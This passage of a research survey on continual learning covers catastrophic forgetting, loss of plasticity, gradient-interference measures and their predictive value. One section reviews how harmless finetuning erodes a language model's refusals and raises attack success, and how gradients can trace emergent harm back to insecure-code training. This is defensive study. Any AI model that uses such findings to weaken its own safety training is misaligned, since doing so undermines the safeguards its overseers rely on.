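| Replay | −9.4 | 226.0 ± 2.4 | −9.2 | 281.3 ± 3.6 |
| Multitask | −9.4 | 225.3 ± 4.6 | −7.9 | 277.1 ± 8.3 |
| FOMAML | −3.1 | 225.9 ± 5.3 | −4.4 | 271.6 ± 7.5 |
| Linear head first | | | −4.5 | 332.1 ± 3.0 |

With random initialization, forgetting varies by more than 22 points, while diversity varies by less than 2, well within the intervals. The rank correlation between them is 0.31 (p = 0.13). Forgetting and transfer had a correlation of about 0.9 on the same benchmark, so the diversity score barely reflected whatever made the features transfer better.

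Among the pretrained networks, one method scored 332, while the rest scored 260 to 281. It starts each task by training only a new linear head, then trains the whole network. FOMAML forgot just as little and scored 272, so low forgetting can't explain the gap. The top-scoring method also used a tenth of the others' learning rate, which would keep its features closer to the pretrained ones. Chen and colleagues found that it retained more accuracy on ImageNet than the other methods did, which they count as another form of not forgetting.

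The evidence for the claim is stronger on two other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.81 on Split ImageNet, which divides ImageNet into 100 tasks, and 0.80 on CLEAR100, which follows the same 100 classes through photographs from successive years. Even there, the pattern isn't perfectly regular. On Split ImageNet, replay lost more points to forgetting than multitask training did (28 versus 17) but scored higher for diversity (289 versus 275).

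### Loss of plasticity

Twenty tasks may also be too few for low diversity to do much harm. Dohare and colleagues studied loss of plasticity over much longer sequences, measuring how well the network learned each new task but not how much it forgot. Psychologists reported loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but until recently it received far less attention than forgetting.

Their version of Permuted MNIST has 800 tasks. The network sees all 60,000 training images of each task once, one at a time, and gets no signal when the pixel ordering changes. Each task is scored by the network's online accuracy on that task's images. In a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, this score rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Shorter runs of 150 tasks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer showed the largest losses in the smallest networks, but even the largest lost some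 plasticity. The decline also appeared when the ordering changed only once every million images.

The study's harder test, Continual ImageNet, is a series of tasks that each require telling two classes apart, such as cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. Each task has 1,200 training images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network trains on them for 250 passes and is then tested on 200 others. The output head is reset for each task. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had dropped to about the level of a linear classifier, or below it, at every learning rate shown. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

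A third experiment added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and, unusually, kept all the old training images available, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. Dohare's group compared the continually trained ResNet-18 with one retrained from scratch on the same classes at each stage. Earlier training helped until there were about 40 classes, then hurt accuracy. With all 100 classes, the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

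The decline came with a growing number of dead units and a falling effective rank in the networks. On Permuted MNIST, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks at one learning rate, and the weights also kept growing. Dohare and colleagues suggest that the network reaches a low-rank solution on each task and starts the next task from there, with fewer useful directions than before. The evidence is correlational, and one remedy preserved plasticity on Permuted MNIST despite producing a lower effective rank than plain training.

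A representation can have a low rank and still suit its task. Separating five classes takes only four directions, and training tends to compress the features towards that minimum. The number of dead units also depends partly on the training settings. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) notes that it changes with the learning rate, and that layers with more inputs tend to have more inactive units.

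Dohare's group also proposed a remedy, continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the least useful units. A unit's usefulness is the size of its activation times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset changes the network's current output very little. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method reset about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. It kept effective rank high, left almost no dead units and prevented the loss of plasticity in all three experiments. It also kept the weights small, so we can't tell from its success which of these changes mattered.

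### Why training doesn't restore the lost units

Joudaki and colleagues asked why gradient descent doesn't simply revive these units when a new task needs them. Consider the weight from unit u to unit v. Its gradient is

∂L/∂w_uv = h(u) · δ(v)

where h(u) is the activation of u and δ(v) is the error signal that reaches v. If v is dead, a small change in its input leaves its output at zero, so δ(v) = 0. None of its incoming weights change, and it stays dead as long as no input activates it. In principle a new task could supply such an input.

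Duplicate units, which have the same incoming and outgoing weights, stay identical after any number of training steps. They have the same activation and receive the same error signal on every image, so their gradients are equal. The proof also covers a broader case, in which the individual weights differ but certain sums of them match. It holds for optimisers such as Adam, provided the duplicates start with the same optimiser state.

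They checked this by training a network on CIFAR-10, doubling its width with exact copies of its units, and training it for another 500 passes through the data. Under plain gradient descent the copies stayed identical, so the extra units added no diversity. Adding random noise to the gradients, or switching units off at random (dropout), let the copies become different. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise about 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start this.

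Units that become duplicates during ordinary training are only approximate copies, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Whether they move back together or drift apart depends on the curvature of the loss around them. In their experiments, Joudaki and colleagues often found that small disturbances could separate the copies.

They also tracked the process in four network designs, including a ResNet and a vision transformer. Each network learned 40 tasks, with five Tiny ImageNet classes and 500 training steps per task. As training accuracy fell, dead or duplicate units accumulated and effective rank declined, though the mix varied by design. Normalisation layers, which keep each unit's inputs in a moderate range, reduced both kinds of failure.

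Their theory implies that a layer with high rank is not necessarily healthy. Lowering a ReLU unit's bias makes it fire less often, which makes its output less correlated with those of other units and tends to raise the layer's rank. It also brings the unit closer to being dead, so trying to increase diversity can cause some of the failures that later reduce diversity.

### Long sequences

Permuted MNIST is a weak test of forgetting but works well for measuring loss of plasticity. Every task is equally hard for a freshly initialised fully connected network, and the roughly 10^1930 possible pixel orderings provide more tasks than any experiment could use. Consecutive tasks have little in common, so earlier learning does little to hide a decline in plasticity by speeding up later tasks.

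Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified, infinitely wide network and proved that shuffling the pixels doesn't change the matrix that governs how fast the network can learn. They conclude that the loss of plasticity comes from the effect of training on earlier tasks, not from the shuffles.

The usual sequences of ten or twenty permutations are too short to show much of this. Dohare and colleagues warn that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, since networks often improve at first. The number of classes limits the length of the split benchmarks, with only five pairs of digits in MNIST and twenty groups of five classes in CIFAR-100. Training longer on each group can still reveal the problem, as it did in the CIFAR-100 experiment, which used 200 passes at each of its twenty stages.

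Nearly all these experiments switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less of an issue when the data change gradually. Dohare's group did find plasticity loss under slow change, in a regression problem where one input bit flips at intervals, but that network had only five hidden units and could never fit its target well.

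In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports tests on transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

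Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, while a model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The delay before decline grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Models also lost plasticity when they trained on a fixed mixture of languages, so the loss doesn't require abrupt switches between languages.

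## How is interference between gradients measured, and what does it show?

Comparing the gradients of two tasks estimates how the next training step on one will change the loss on the other, whereas probes and diversity scores describe a network's features at the moment of testing.

### Predicting the change in the old loss

Let g_old be the gradient of the old task's loss at the current weights θ, and g_new the gradient of the new task's loss. A step of size s on the new task moves the weights to θ − s·g_new. If the step is small, the old loss changes in proportion to its slope:

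L_old(θ − s·g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − s ⟨g_old, g_new⟩

The inner product ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ multiplies the gradients of the old and new losses weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, a gradient step on the new loss also lowers the old one, which researchers call transfer. If it is negative, the step raises the old loss, which they call interference.

If a network has two weights, with gradients g_old = (1, 0.5) on the old task and g_new = (1, −3) on the new one, the inner product is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. A gradient step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises the old loss by about 0.05. Lowering the first weight would help both tasks, but they need opposite changes to the second weight, and this conflict outweighs the agreement because the new loss is so steep in that weight. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their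 cosine, about −0.14, or an angle of 98 degrees.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) applies this definition to any two training examples. The inner product of their gradients is the same in either order, so at given weights, a step on either example has the same effect on the other. If the two examples rely on separate weights, the inner product is zero, so there is neither interference nor transfer.

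### Using the inner product as a constraint

GEM uses this estimate to check each training step against the stored examples of every old task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato required only that no single step raise the loss on those examples, because comparing the loss with its value at the end of the previous task would require a saved copy of the network. A step may still lower the loss on an old task. The check assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task well.

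When a step breaks the rule, finding the nearest gradient that obeys it is an optimisation problem with one variable per weight, or about 1.1 million for the CIFAR-100 network. An equivalent problem has only one variable per old task, so at most 19 variables in a sequence of 20 tasks. Most of the computation goes into finding a separate gradient for every old task at every step.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced this cost by replacing the separate constraints with a single one. A-GEM computes one reference gradient g_ref from a random batch of stored examples of all old tasks. If ⟨g_new, g_ref⟩ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

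g̃ = g_new − (⟨g_new, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

With a single old task, both methods give the same answer. In the example, the fraction is −0.5/1.25 = −0.4, so the corrected step direction is (1, −3) + 0.4 × (1, 0.5) = (1.4, −2.8). Its inner product with the old gradient is 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. The new task's loss still falls 98% as fast as it would without the correction.

If another old task has gradient (1, −0.5), the average of the old gradients is (1, 0). Its inner product with (1, −3) is positive, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged even though the step raises the loss on the original old task, whereas GEM would still correct it. Chaudhry and colleagues accept this trade-off. GEM better protects the worst-affected task, but it may block a step that would have lowered the average loss on old tasks.

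Both methods depend on the stored examples. Riemer and colleagues ran GEM on twenty permuted-digit tasks with memories of different sizes. Final accuracy was 83.0% with 5,120 stored examples, 69.3% with 500, and 55.4% with 200, which is about one example per digit per task. Finetuning, which stores no examples, also scored 55.4%.

### Adding the constraint to replay

GEM uses stored examples only to limit training on the new task. Hess and colleagues tested whether the same correction would shrink the stability gap if the network also trained on the stored examples. In experiments they had registered in advance, they combined the gradients during task t as

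g_joint = (1/t) g_new + (1 − 1/t) g_old

and applied GEM's or A-GEM's correction to g_joint. The table gives the average minimum accuracy followed by the final average accuracy, in percent, with several passes over each task:

| Benchmark | Replay | Replay + A-GEM | Replay + GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 / 91.9 | 82.5 / 91.8 | 84.1 / 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 33.2 / 48.6 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 7.2 / 23.9 |
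| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 / 22.8 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 7.1 |
| Split MiniImageNet | 8.6 / 16.9 | 8.3 / 16.9 | 0.0 / 4.7 |

GEM's correction helped slightly on rotated digits and did great damage on photographs. A-GEM's correction changed almost nothing, probably because g_joint already contains the old gradient. Its inner product with g_old is therefore negative only when ⟨g_new, g_old⟩ is below −(t − 1)‖g_old‖². In the two-weight example with t = 2, the joint gradient is (1, −1.25) and its inner product with the old gradient is +0.375, so the step needs no correction. In a single-pass version of the domain-incremental test, A-GEM's correction never took effect. GEM compares the step with each old task separately, so it corrects the step more often, and in that test its corrections seemed mostly to disrupt learning. GEM also took 252 seconds to train on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 59 for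 plain replay.

### Measuring a whole run

A single inner product describes one step. Researchers describe a run by averaging, adding up or tabulating many of them.

Each time a new example arrived, Riemer and colleagues computed the inner products between its gradient and the gradients of five examples drawn at random from everything the network had seen. Over whole runs with replay, the mean inner product was −0.57 on permuted digits and −1.65 on rotated digits. With their own method, meta-experience replay (MER), the means were +0.04 and +0.02.

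MER aims to minimise the loss L_i + L_j − α⟨g_i, g_j⟩ for two examples i and j, which is lower when their gradients g_i and g_j point the same way. Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, so MER approximates it. It takes several ordinary steps, one example at a time, from weights θ_0 to θ_k, and then moves only part of the way, to θ_0 + β(θ_k − θ_0). Repeating this favours weights at which the examples' gradients align. With 200 stored examples on permuted digits, MER reached 73.5% accuracy, 18 percentage points above GEM.

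A method can retain old tasks well even when the average inner product between gradients is negative. Riemer's versions of plain replay had strongly negative averages but retained old tasks at least as well as GEM did. New examples kept raising the losses on old tasks, and replayed examples kept lowering them again. The inner product measures the effect of the new examples before replay counteracts it.

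*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* links single steps to forgetting over a run through cumulative gradient alignment, the sum of the inner products at every step, each multiplied by the learning rate. The paper proves an upper bound on forgetting of the old training data. The bound falls as this sum rises, and it grows with the squares of the learning rates. Computing the sum requires recalculating the old task's gradient throughout the run, because that gradient changes as the weights change.

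Comparing gradients for every pair of tasks can show which tasks conflict. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compared them for a language model on ten algorithmic tasks and six algebra tasks. Across the 60 pairs with one task from each group, the mean cosine between gradients was −0.01, so training on one group should have had almost no immediate effect on the other. In a model that also processes images, every pair of tasks had a positive cosine. These figures come from the output layer and the last two blocks of the network, so they don't show conflicts in earlier layers.

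The inner product of two gradients predicts the change in loss, while the cosine is useful for comparing layers whose gradients differ greatly in size. If the old gradient in the two-weight example were a hundred times smaller, the cosine would still be −0.14, but the old loss would rise by only 0.0005. The two measures can also rank gradients differently. In only seven of nine comparisons in *Beyond Forgetting* did the gradient with the higher cosine to a reference gradient also have the higher inner product.

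The inner product is a sum over weights, so it splits exactly into one part per layer, and a positive total can hide a conflict in one of them. Freezing some layers also changes the total, because only the weights that train can interfere. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) goes further and computes a score for each attention head, a small component of a language model:

conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

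It is 0 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Cosines between gradients are hard to interpret when computed over a whole large network. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.03 for a thousand weights and 0.00003 for a billion. A cosine of 0.01 could therefore be noise in a small layer or a strong signal across a large model.

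### Why the estimate can miss forgetting

The estimate treats the old loss as linear, but after training on the old task the network is near a minimum, where the loss curves upward. Suppose the old loss is ½θ² for a single weight θ that starts at its best value, 0, and the new task's gradient is always −1. The old gradient is zero at the start, so the inner product is zero and predicts no forgetting. After ten steps of size 0.1, the weight is at 1 and the old loss has risen to 0.5. Recomputing the inner product at every step and adding up the predictions gives 0.45, which is much closer but still too low, because the old loss also curves upward within each step.

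*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that first-order predictions captured little of the measured rise in the old loss in real networks, and some wrongly predicted that this loss would fall. The paper also found that updates for a new task move unusually far along the directions in which the old loss curves most steeply. Only a few directions are that steep, so a random update would move very little along them.

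Interference also depends on the optimiser. The formula assumes that the network moves along the raw gradient, but most networks train with optimisers that change the direction. On its first step, Adam divides each weight's gradient by its absolute value, so g_new = (1, −3) becomes a move along (1, −1). The inner product of that move with the old gradient is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the old loss falls by about as much as it rose under plain gradient descent.

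Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, measure interference using the actual change in the weights. For each layer, they take the inner product of that change with the gradient of the network's output on an old example. In an image network trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the strongest 10% of update directions accounted for 63.5% of the measured interference. The figure was 29.0% with Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over directions. Replacing AdamW with Muon also raised accuracy in all ten of their class-incremental tests.

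Even the sign of the inner product can depend on how the network is parameterized. If the second weight in the example is written as u/2, with u as the new parameter, the network computes the same function, but the chain rule halves the second entry of both gradients. They become (1, 0.25) and (1, −1.5), and the inner product changes from −0.5 to +0.625. This can happen in practice, because halving the weights into a ReLU unit and doubling the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

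Measuring interference requires data from the old task, which a continual learner may not have. A small sample gives a noisy estimate of the old task's gradient. The noise matters most just after a task switch, when the true gradient is close to zero and chance may largely decide the sign of its inner product with the new task's gradient.

### Overlap between tasks

Measuring interference with the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss avoids part of this problem. When the network already gets an old example right, the loss gradient almost vanishes, but the output gradient still shows which weights the answer depends on.

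Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). According to this theory, the output gradients φ(x) of a very wide network barely change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with φ(x) as its features. Collect the features of the old task's examples as the rows of a matrix, and do the same for the new task. Let the columns of V_old and V_new be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions each set of features uses. The overlap matrix is

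O = V_oldᵀ V_new

Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. A value of 1 means the tasks share a direction, and a value of 0 means the paired directions are orthogonal.

In this model, the change in the old predictions depends on how strongly the old examples use each direction, the overlap, and the network's remaining error on the new task. If the network already solves the new task, the old predictions do not change, however large the overlap.

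On Rotated MNIST, Doan and colleagues found that a smaller largest singular value of O went with a smaller drop in accuracy between tasks 1 and 15. They also tested orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which stores output gradients from old tasks and removes those directions from every later step, and their own variant, PCA-OGD, which stores only the main directions. Final average accuracies, in percent, were:

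| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 76.8 | 66.1 | 56.1 |
| A-GEM | 83.4 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| OGD | 81.0 | 77.4 | 69.8 |
| PCA-OGD | 81.4 | 82.1 | 72.7 |

The theory's main assumption is that the kernel stays constant, and how well this held on each benchmark explains much of this pattern. On Split CIFAR the kernel stopped changing after one task, so the stored gradients stayed accurate. On the digit benchmarks the kernel kept changing, and A-GEM had the advantage because it recomputes its gradients at each step.

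Unlike the inner product of two gradients, the overlap measure used by Doan and colleagues has no sign. They define forgetting as the squared change in predictions on the old task, so an improvement also counts as forgetting. The measure shows how exposed the old task is to change, but not whether the change does harm, so that has to be tested separately.

### Task similarity and forgetting

Overlap and remaining error help explain why forgetting doesn't simply rise or fall with task similarity. A linear model with one example per task illustrates this. Both feature vectors have length 1, and their inner product is c. The model first learns to output exactly 1 on the old example, then learns the new one. If the new answer is also 1, the model already outputs c on the new example, so the remaining error is 1 − c, and correcting it changes the output on the old example by c(1 − c). If the new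 answer is −1, the change is −c(1 + c).

| Overlap c | Change in the old output, same answer | Change in the old output, opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity when the answers agree, but it keeps increasing with similarity when they conflict. The inner product of the loss gradients at the start of the new task is zero in every row, because the model fits the old example perfectly.

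Experiments and theory support both parts of this picture. Ramasesh and colleagues, who had found the peak in forgetting on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, found it again when they mixed images from the old task into a dissimilar new task in varying proportions. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates similarity of features from similarity of the readout, the step that turns features into answers. When one was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. In the analytical model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the peak appears only when the model has far more parameters than it needs. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) proves that for linear models, more similar tasks always reduce the average error across tasks but can increase forgetting.

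*Formalizing Forgetting* instead found that forgetting rose steadily with the number of classes that the first and final tasks did not share. Its models trained on a fixed first task, then on four others, and then on a final task that shared some classes with the first. This result is probably a special case, because training on shared classes amounts to replaying part of the first task. A gradient measure would have to account for both the overlap and the answers to predict all of these results.

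### Language models of different sizes

Researchers now often compare gradients in language models, where one network learns many things in mixed order. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* to investigate why larger models learn rare skills that smaller ones miss. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added an invented task that required learning an order over 100 arbitrary tokens. In the gradient experiment, they inserted 100 examples of the task every 100 batches.

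In one study, researchers computed a reference gradient from all 10,000 examples of the task and measured its cosine with the gradient of the ordinary text in each batch, using only the neurons in the first layer that mattered most for the task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the cosine averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the model with 20 million parameters, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely from batch to batch.

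Huang and colleagues interpret this as less interference in larger models, but a positive average cosine would mean transfer under Riemer's definition. The swings are better evidence for their view, since a small model that random updates keep pushing back and forth will struggle to build on what it learned 100 batches earlier. But smaller models have fewer weights per neuron, and random cosines are larger in fewer dimensions, so chance alone would produce some of the extra spread. A separate experiment that didn't use gradients also supports their account. The model learned the task less well when they kept the total number of examples fixed but inserted them in larger, less frequent groups.

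Their theory also depends on the size of the gradients. Once a larger model has learned the common tasks well, little error remains on them, so their gradients shrink and do less damage to rare skills. The cosine between two gradients does not reflect this effect because it ignores their size.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Infinite Faculty, 2026), an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, argues more broadly that the current practice of training language models in several very different stages would fail if each stage badly disrupted the last. It acknowledges that scale and pretraining have reduced interference but not eliminated it.

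Gradients can partly predict what a model will forget. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) examined benchmark questions whose gradients conflicted with further training, and compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, forgot 48.9% of the strong-conflict questions on a general knowledge test and 1.4% of the weak-conflict ones. On medical questions the figures were 62.8% and 20.6%, so weak conflict did not always mean little forgetting.

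### Safety training and skill training

Conflict between gradients may be one reason why finetuning on harmless data can undo a language model's safety training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of the user's task and of a safety objective had a negative inner product in a large fraction of finetuning steps. Its remedy, which resembles A-GEM's, is to pick one of the two gradients at random when they conflict and remove the part that opposes the other. The choice is random so that the same objective doesn't always lose part of its gradient.

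Interference from safety training can also damage a model's general skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates the main directions of the gradients for general skills and removes them from each safety update, recomputing the directions at intervals.

These methods assume that conflicting gradients cause the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by finetuning on harmless examples chosen for the direction of their gradients. Avoiding examples with conflicting gradients reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, and ordinary drift during finetuning was enough to disrupt refusals.

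*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) collects evidence that finetuning on ordinary instructions can sharply reduce refusals within five steps, and that simple measures of similarity between the finetuning task and safety predict the damage poorly. Random updates should mostly miss the few directions that refusals depend on, because two random directions in a huge network are almost perpendicular. The damage fits the finding that updates instead tend to lie along steep directions of the old loss.

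Gradients can still help trace harm back to its source, but not always reliably. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after finetuning on insecure code. It tried to pick out the insecure code by scoring each training example on how closely its gradient matched the gradients of the model's harmful outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.865 for a Mistral model and only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

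In some experiments, the size of a gradient was more useful than its direction. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Attacks on the model succeeded 2.1% of the time before finetuning. Afterwards the rate was 18.4% if the examples had the largest gradients, 12.7% if they were chosen at random and 5.8% if their gradients were of medium size. The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with short answers, unlike the long replies the model had learned to give.

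Gradient direction gave a much weaker signal. Cosines between gradients are close to zero when computed over all the weights of a huge network, so Bach and colleagues compared gradients only on the 1,000 weights in each part of the network that safety training had changed most. In the final layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards undoing the safety training, with a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 in one set of weights. The middle layers showed no difference. Gradient clipping, a standard precaution that limits the size of each update, protected the model less well than leaving out the examples with large gradients.

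## Do these measures tell us anything accuracy does not, and should benchmarks report them?

Two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how well their features still separate the old classes, how fast they learn the next task, and how much accuracy they lose with each update. In Davari's experiments, for example, widening a finetuned network hardly changed its accuracy on the first task, but a probe trained on the wider network's features classified that task more accurately.

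Such differences aren't enough to justify adding a measure to a benchmark. The measure should also predict something a user cares about, such as accuracy on the next task, and do so better than a number that is easier to compute, such as the training loss or the count of tasks so far. A probe's accuracy is what an engineer would get by refitting the head on the same labelled data, so a probe nearly meets this standard by construction. Measures of rank, dead units and gradients need evidence that they meet it. No measure can fix a badly designed experiment, as Farquhar and Gal argued about accuracy metrics.

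### Do rank, dead units and weight size predict later learning?

Dohare and colleagues found that as their networks lost plasticity, effective rank fell, the number of dead units rose, and the weights grew larger. This does not show that these measures can predict plasticity loss. Weights and features have to change during training, and *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that any two quantities that keep moving away from their starting values may look correlated.

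*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) showed that feature rank, feature sparsity, weight norm and the rank of the weight matrices can each rise with plasticity in some learning problems and fall as plasticity rises in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that none of the earlier explanations, including falling rank and fewer active units, was sufficient in every setting it tested. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), a deep linear network kept its plasticity even though its weights grew steadily.

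Weight size and dormant units are also inconsistent signs of plasticity loss in language models. In the multilingual experiments of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the average weight in a model with 106 million parameters shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while the model got worse at learning Vietnamese. A model with 12 million parameters lost more plasticity than the larger ones, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

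*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) collects these experimental counterexamples on weight norm, dormant units and rank, and adds proofs about rank. The first proof uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and n possible inputs. Each of the first n − 2 inputs activates its own unit, the last two activate none, and all the output weights are zero. The representation then has n − 2 equal singular values, so its effective rank is n − 2, or 98 out of a possible 100 when there are 100 inputs.

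Suppose the network then gets a new task whose correct outputs are 0 for the first n − 2 inputs, +1 for the next and −1 for the last. The network outputs 0 for everything, so it errs only on the two inputs that activate no units. Those inputs produce no gradient, so the network will never improve at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random first-layer weights would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one step. Rank can't reveal the problem because it is calculated without the labels, and here the labels depend on exactly what the representation lacks.

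A second construction does the same for a two-class task, though the proof covers only training on the full dataset at every step. Both constructions are also counterexamples for the rank of the neural tangent kernel. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are stylised. The proofs show that high rank guarantees nothing, but it can still be a useful measure on average.

### Predicting from the gradient of the new task

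Their alternative, optimisation readiness, does use the new task's labels. Let L be the new task's loss, g its gradient over all the data, and ĝ the gradient on a small random batch. Then

OR = (‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖²)

For a small step, the first factor is proportional to the fraction of the loss that the step removes. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when gradients vary so much between batches that the noise outweighs their common direction. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, the expected fraction of the loss removed by one step is at least a constant times OR.

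They tested it on networks saved at intervals during 800 Permuted MNIST tasks and during a long regression problem whose inputs change slowly. For each pair of saved networks, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which one would reduce its loss by the larger fraction on a held-out task. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps | Regression, 1 step |
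|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 90.6 | 89.9 | 98.7 |
| Effective rank | 85.8 | 87.3 | 69.8 |
| 99% rank | 82.8 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| Rank of the loss curvature | 82.1 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Share of active units | 34.6 | 39.1 | 67.1 |

Effective rank did well on Permuted MNIST, despite the worst-case counterexamples, but the comparison doesn't control for training time. The networks' ability to learn rose quickly at first and then declined, so any measure that falls during training would order many pairs correctly. Ties count as errors, which penalises measures with few possible values. The regression network has only ten hidden units, so its share of active units can take eleven values.

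Optimisation readiness also has an advantage over the other measures because it uses the gradient of the same task on which the researchers then measured progress. On images of clothing with shuffled pixels, a kind of task the networks had never trained on, the squared size of that gradient alone ordered 96.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 97.1% for readiness and 88.9% for effective rank. Most of readiness's gain over effective rank therefore comes from using the new labels. Someone who has those labels can also train a copy of the network for a hundred steps and measure its progress directly, though readiness takes less computation. On the regression problem, readiness beat every other measure with only ten labelled examples, but on Permuted MNIST, readiness computed from a small sample sometimes did worse than rank measures computed from all the data.

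### Predicting without the new task

Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, proposes a measure for cases where the next task is unknown. Local redundancy describes how varied a set of answers the network could reach with one small gradient step. The exact quantity is intractable, so Cheng proves that, for a very small maximum step size ε, it is at least about

ε · E‖∇L(θ; x, y)‖²

for any inputs x, if the labels y come at random from the network's own predictions. Cheng uses pictures of randomly placed coloured rectangles and circles. The network never trains on them. They serve only to measure how strongly its weights would respond to arbitrary labels.

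Cheng trained a convolutional network on 3,000 Continual ImageNet tasks and compared each measure with the network's average accuracy on the following ten tasks. Accuracy drifts downwards, so the task number alone predicts it well. Cheng removed that trend first and correlated the measures with what remained:

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 | 0.088 |
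| Distance from initial weights | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Weight norm | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Gradient size on real training data | 0.016 | 0.050 |

Cheng prints these figures multiplied by 100, so 0.089 appears as 8.9. A correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Some pairs of classes are much harder to tell apart than others, which would keep any measure's correlation well below 1, but 0.089 is still weak. Cheng also states that local redundancy outperforms effective rank but gives no correlation for effective rank. As printed, the correlation for dormant units is positive, so networks with more of them did slightly better on later tasks, the opposite of the usual account.

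In a second experiment, Cheng pretrained a forecasting model on readings from one electricity transformer station and finetuned it on readings from another. The saved version with the highest local redundancy ended with an average error of 0.1937, against 0.1952 for the version with the lowest validation loss. The standard errors over 120 runs were about 0.0005, so the gain is probably real, but it is under 1%. Choosing the version with the fewest dormant units (0.1960) or the smallest weights (0.1968) did no better than validation loss. Choosing with a brief linear probe on labelled data from the second station gave the lowest error (0.1918).

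### Do measures of forgetting agree with one another?

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four optimisers using four measures:

- Retention is accuracy on the first task after the network has learned the second.
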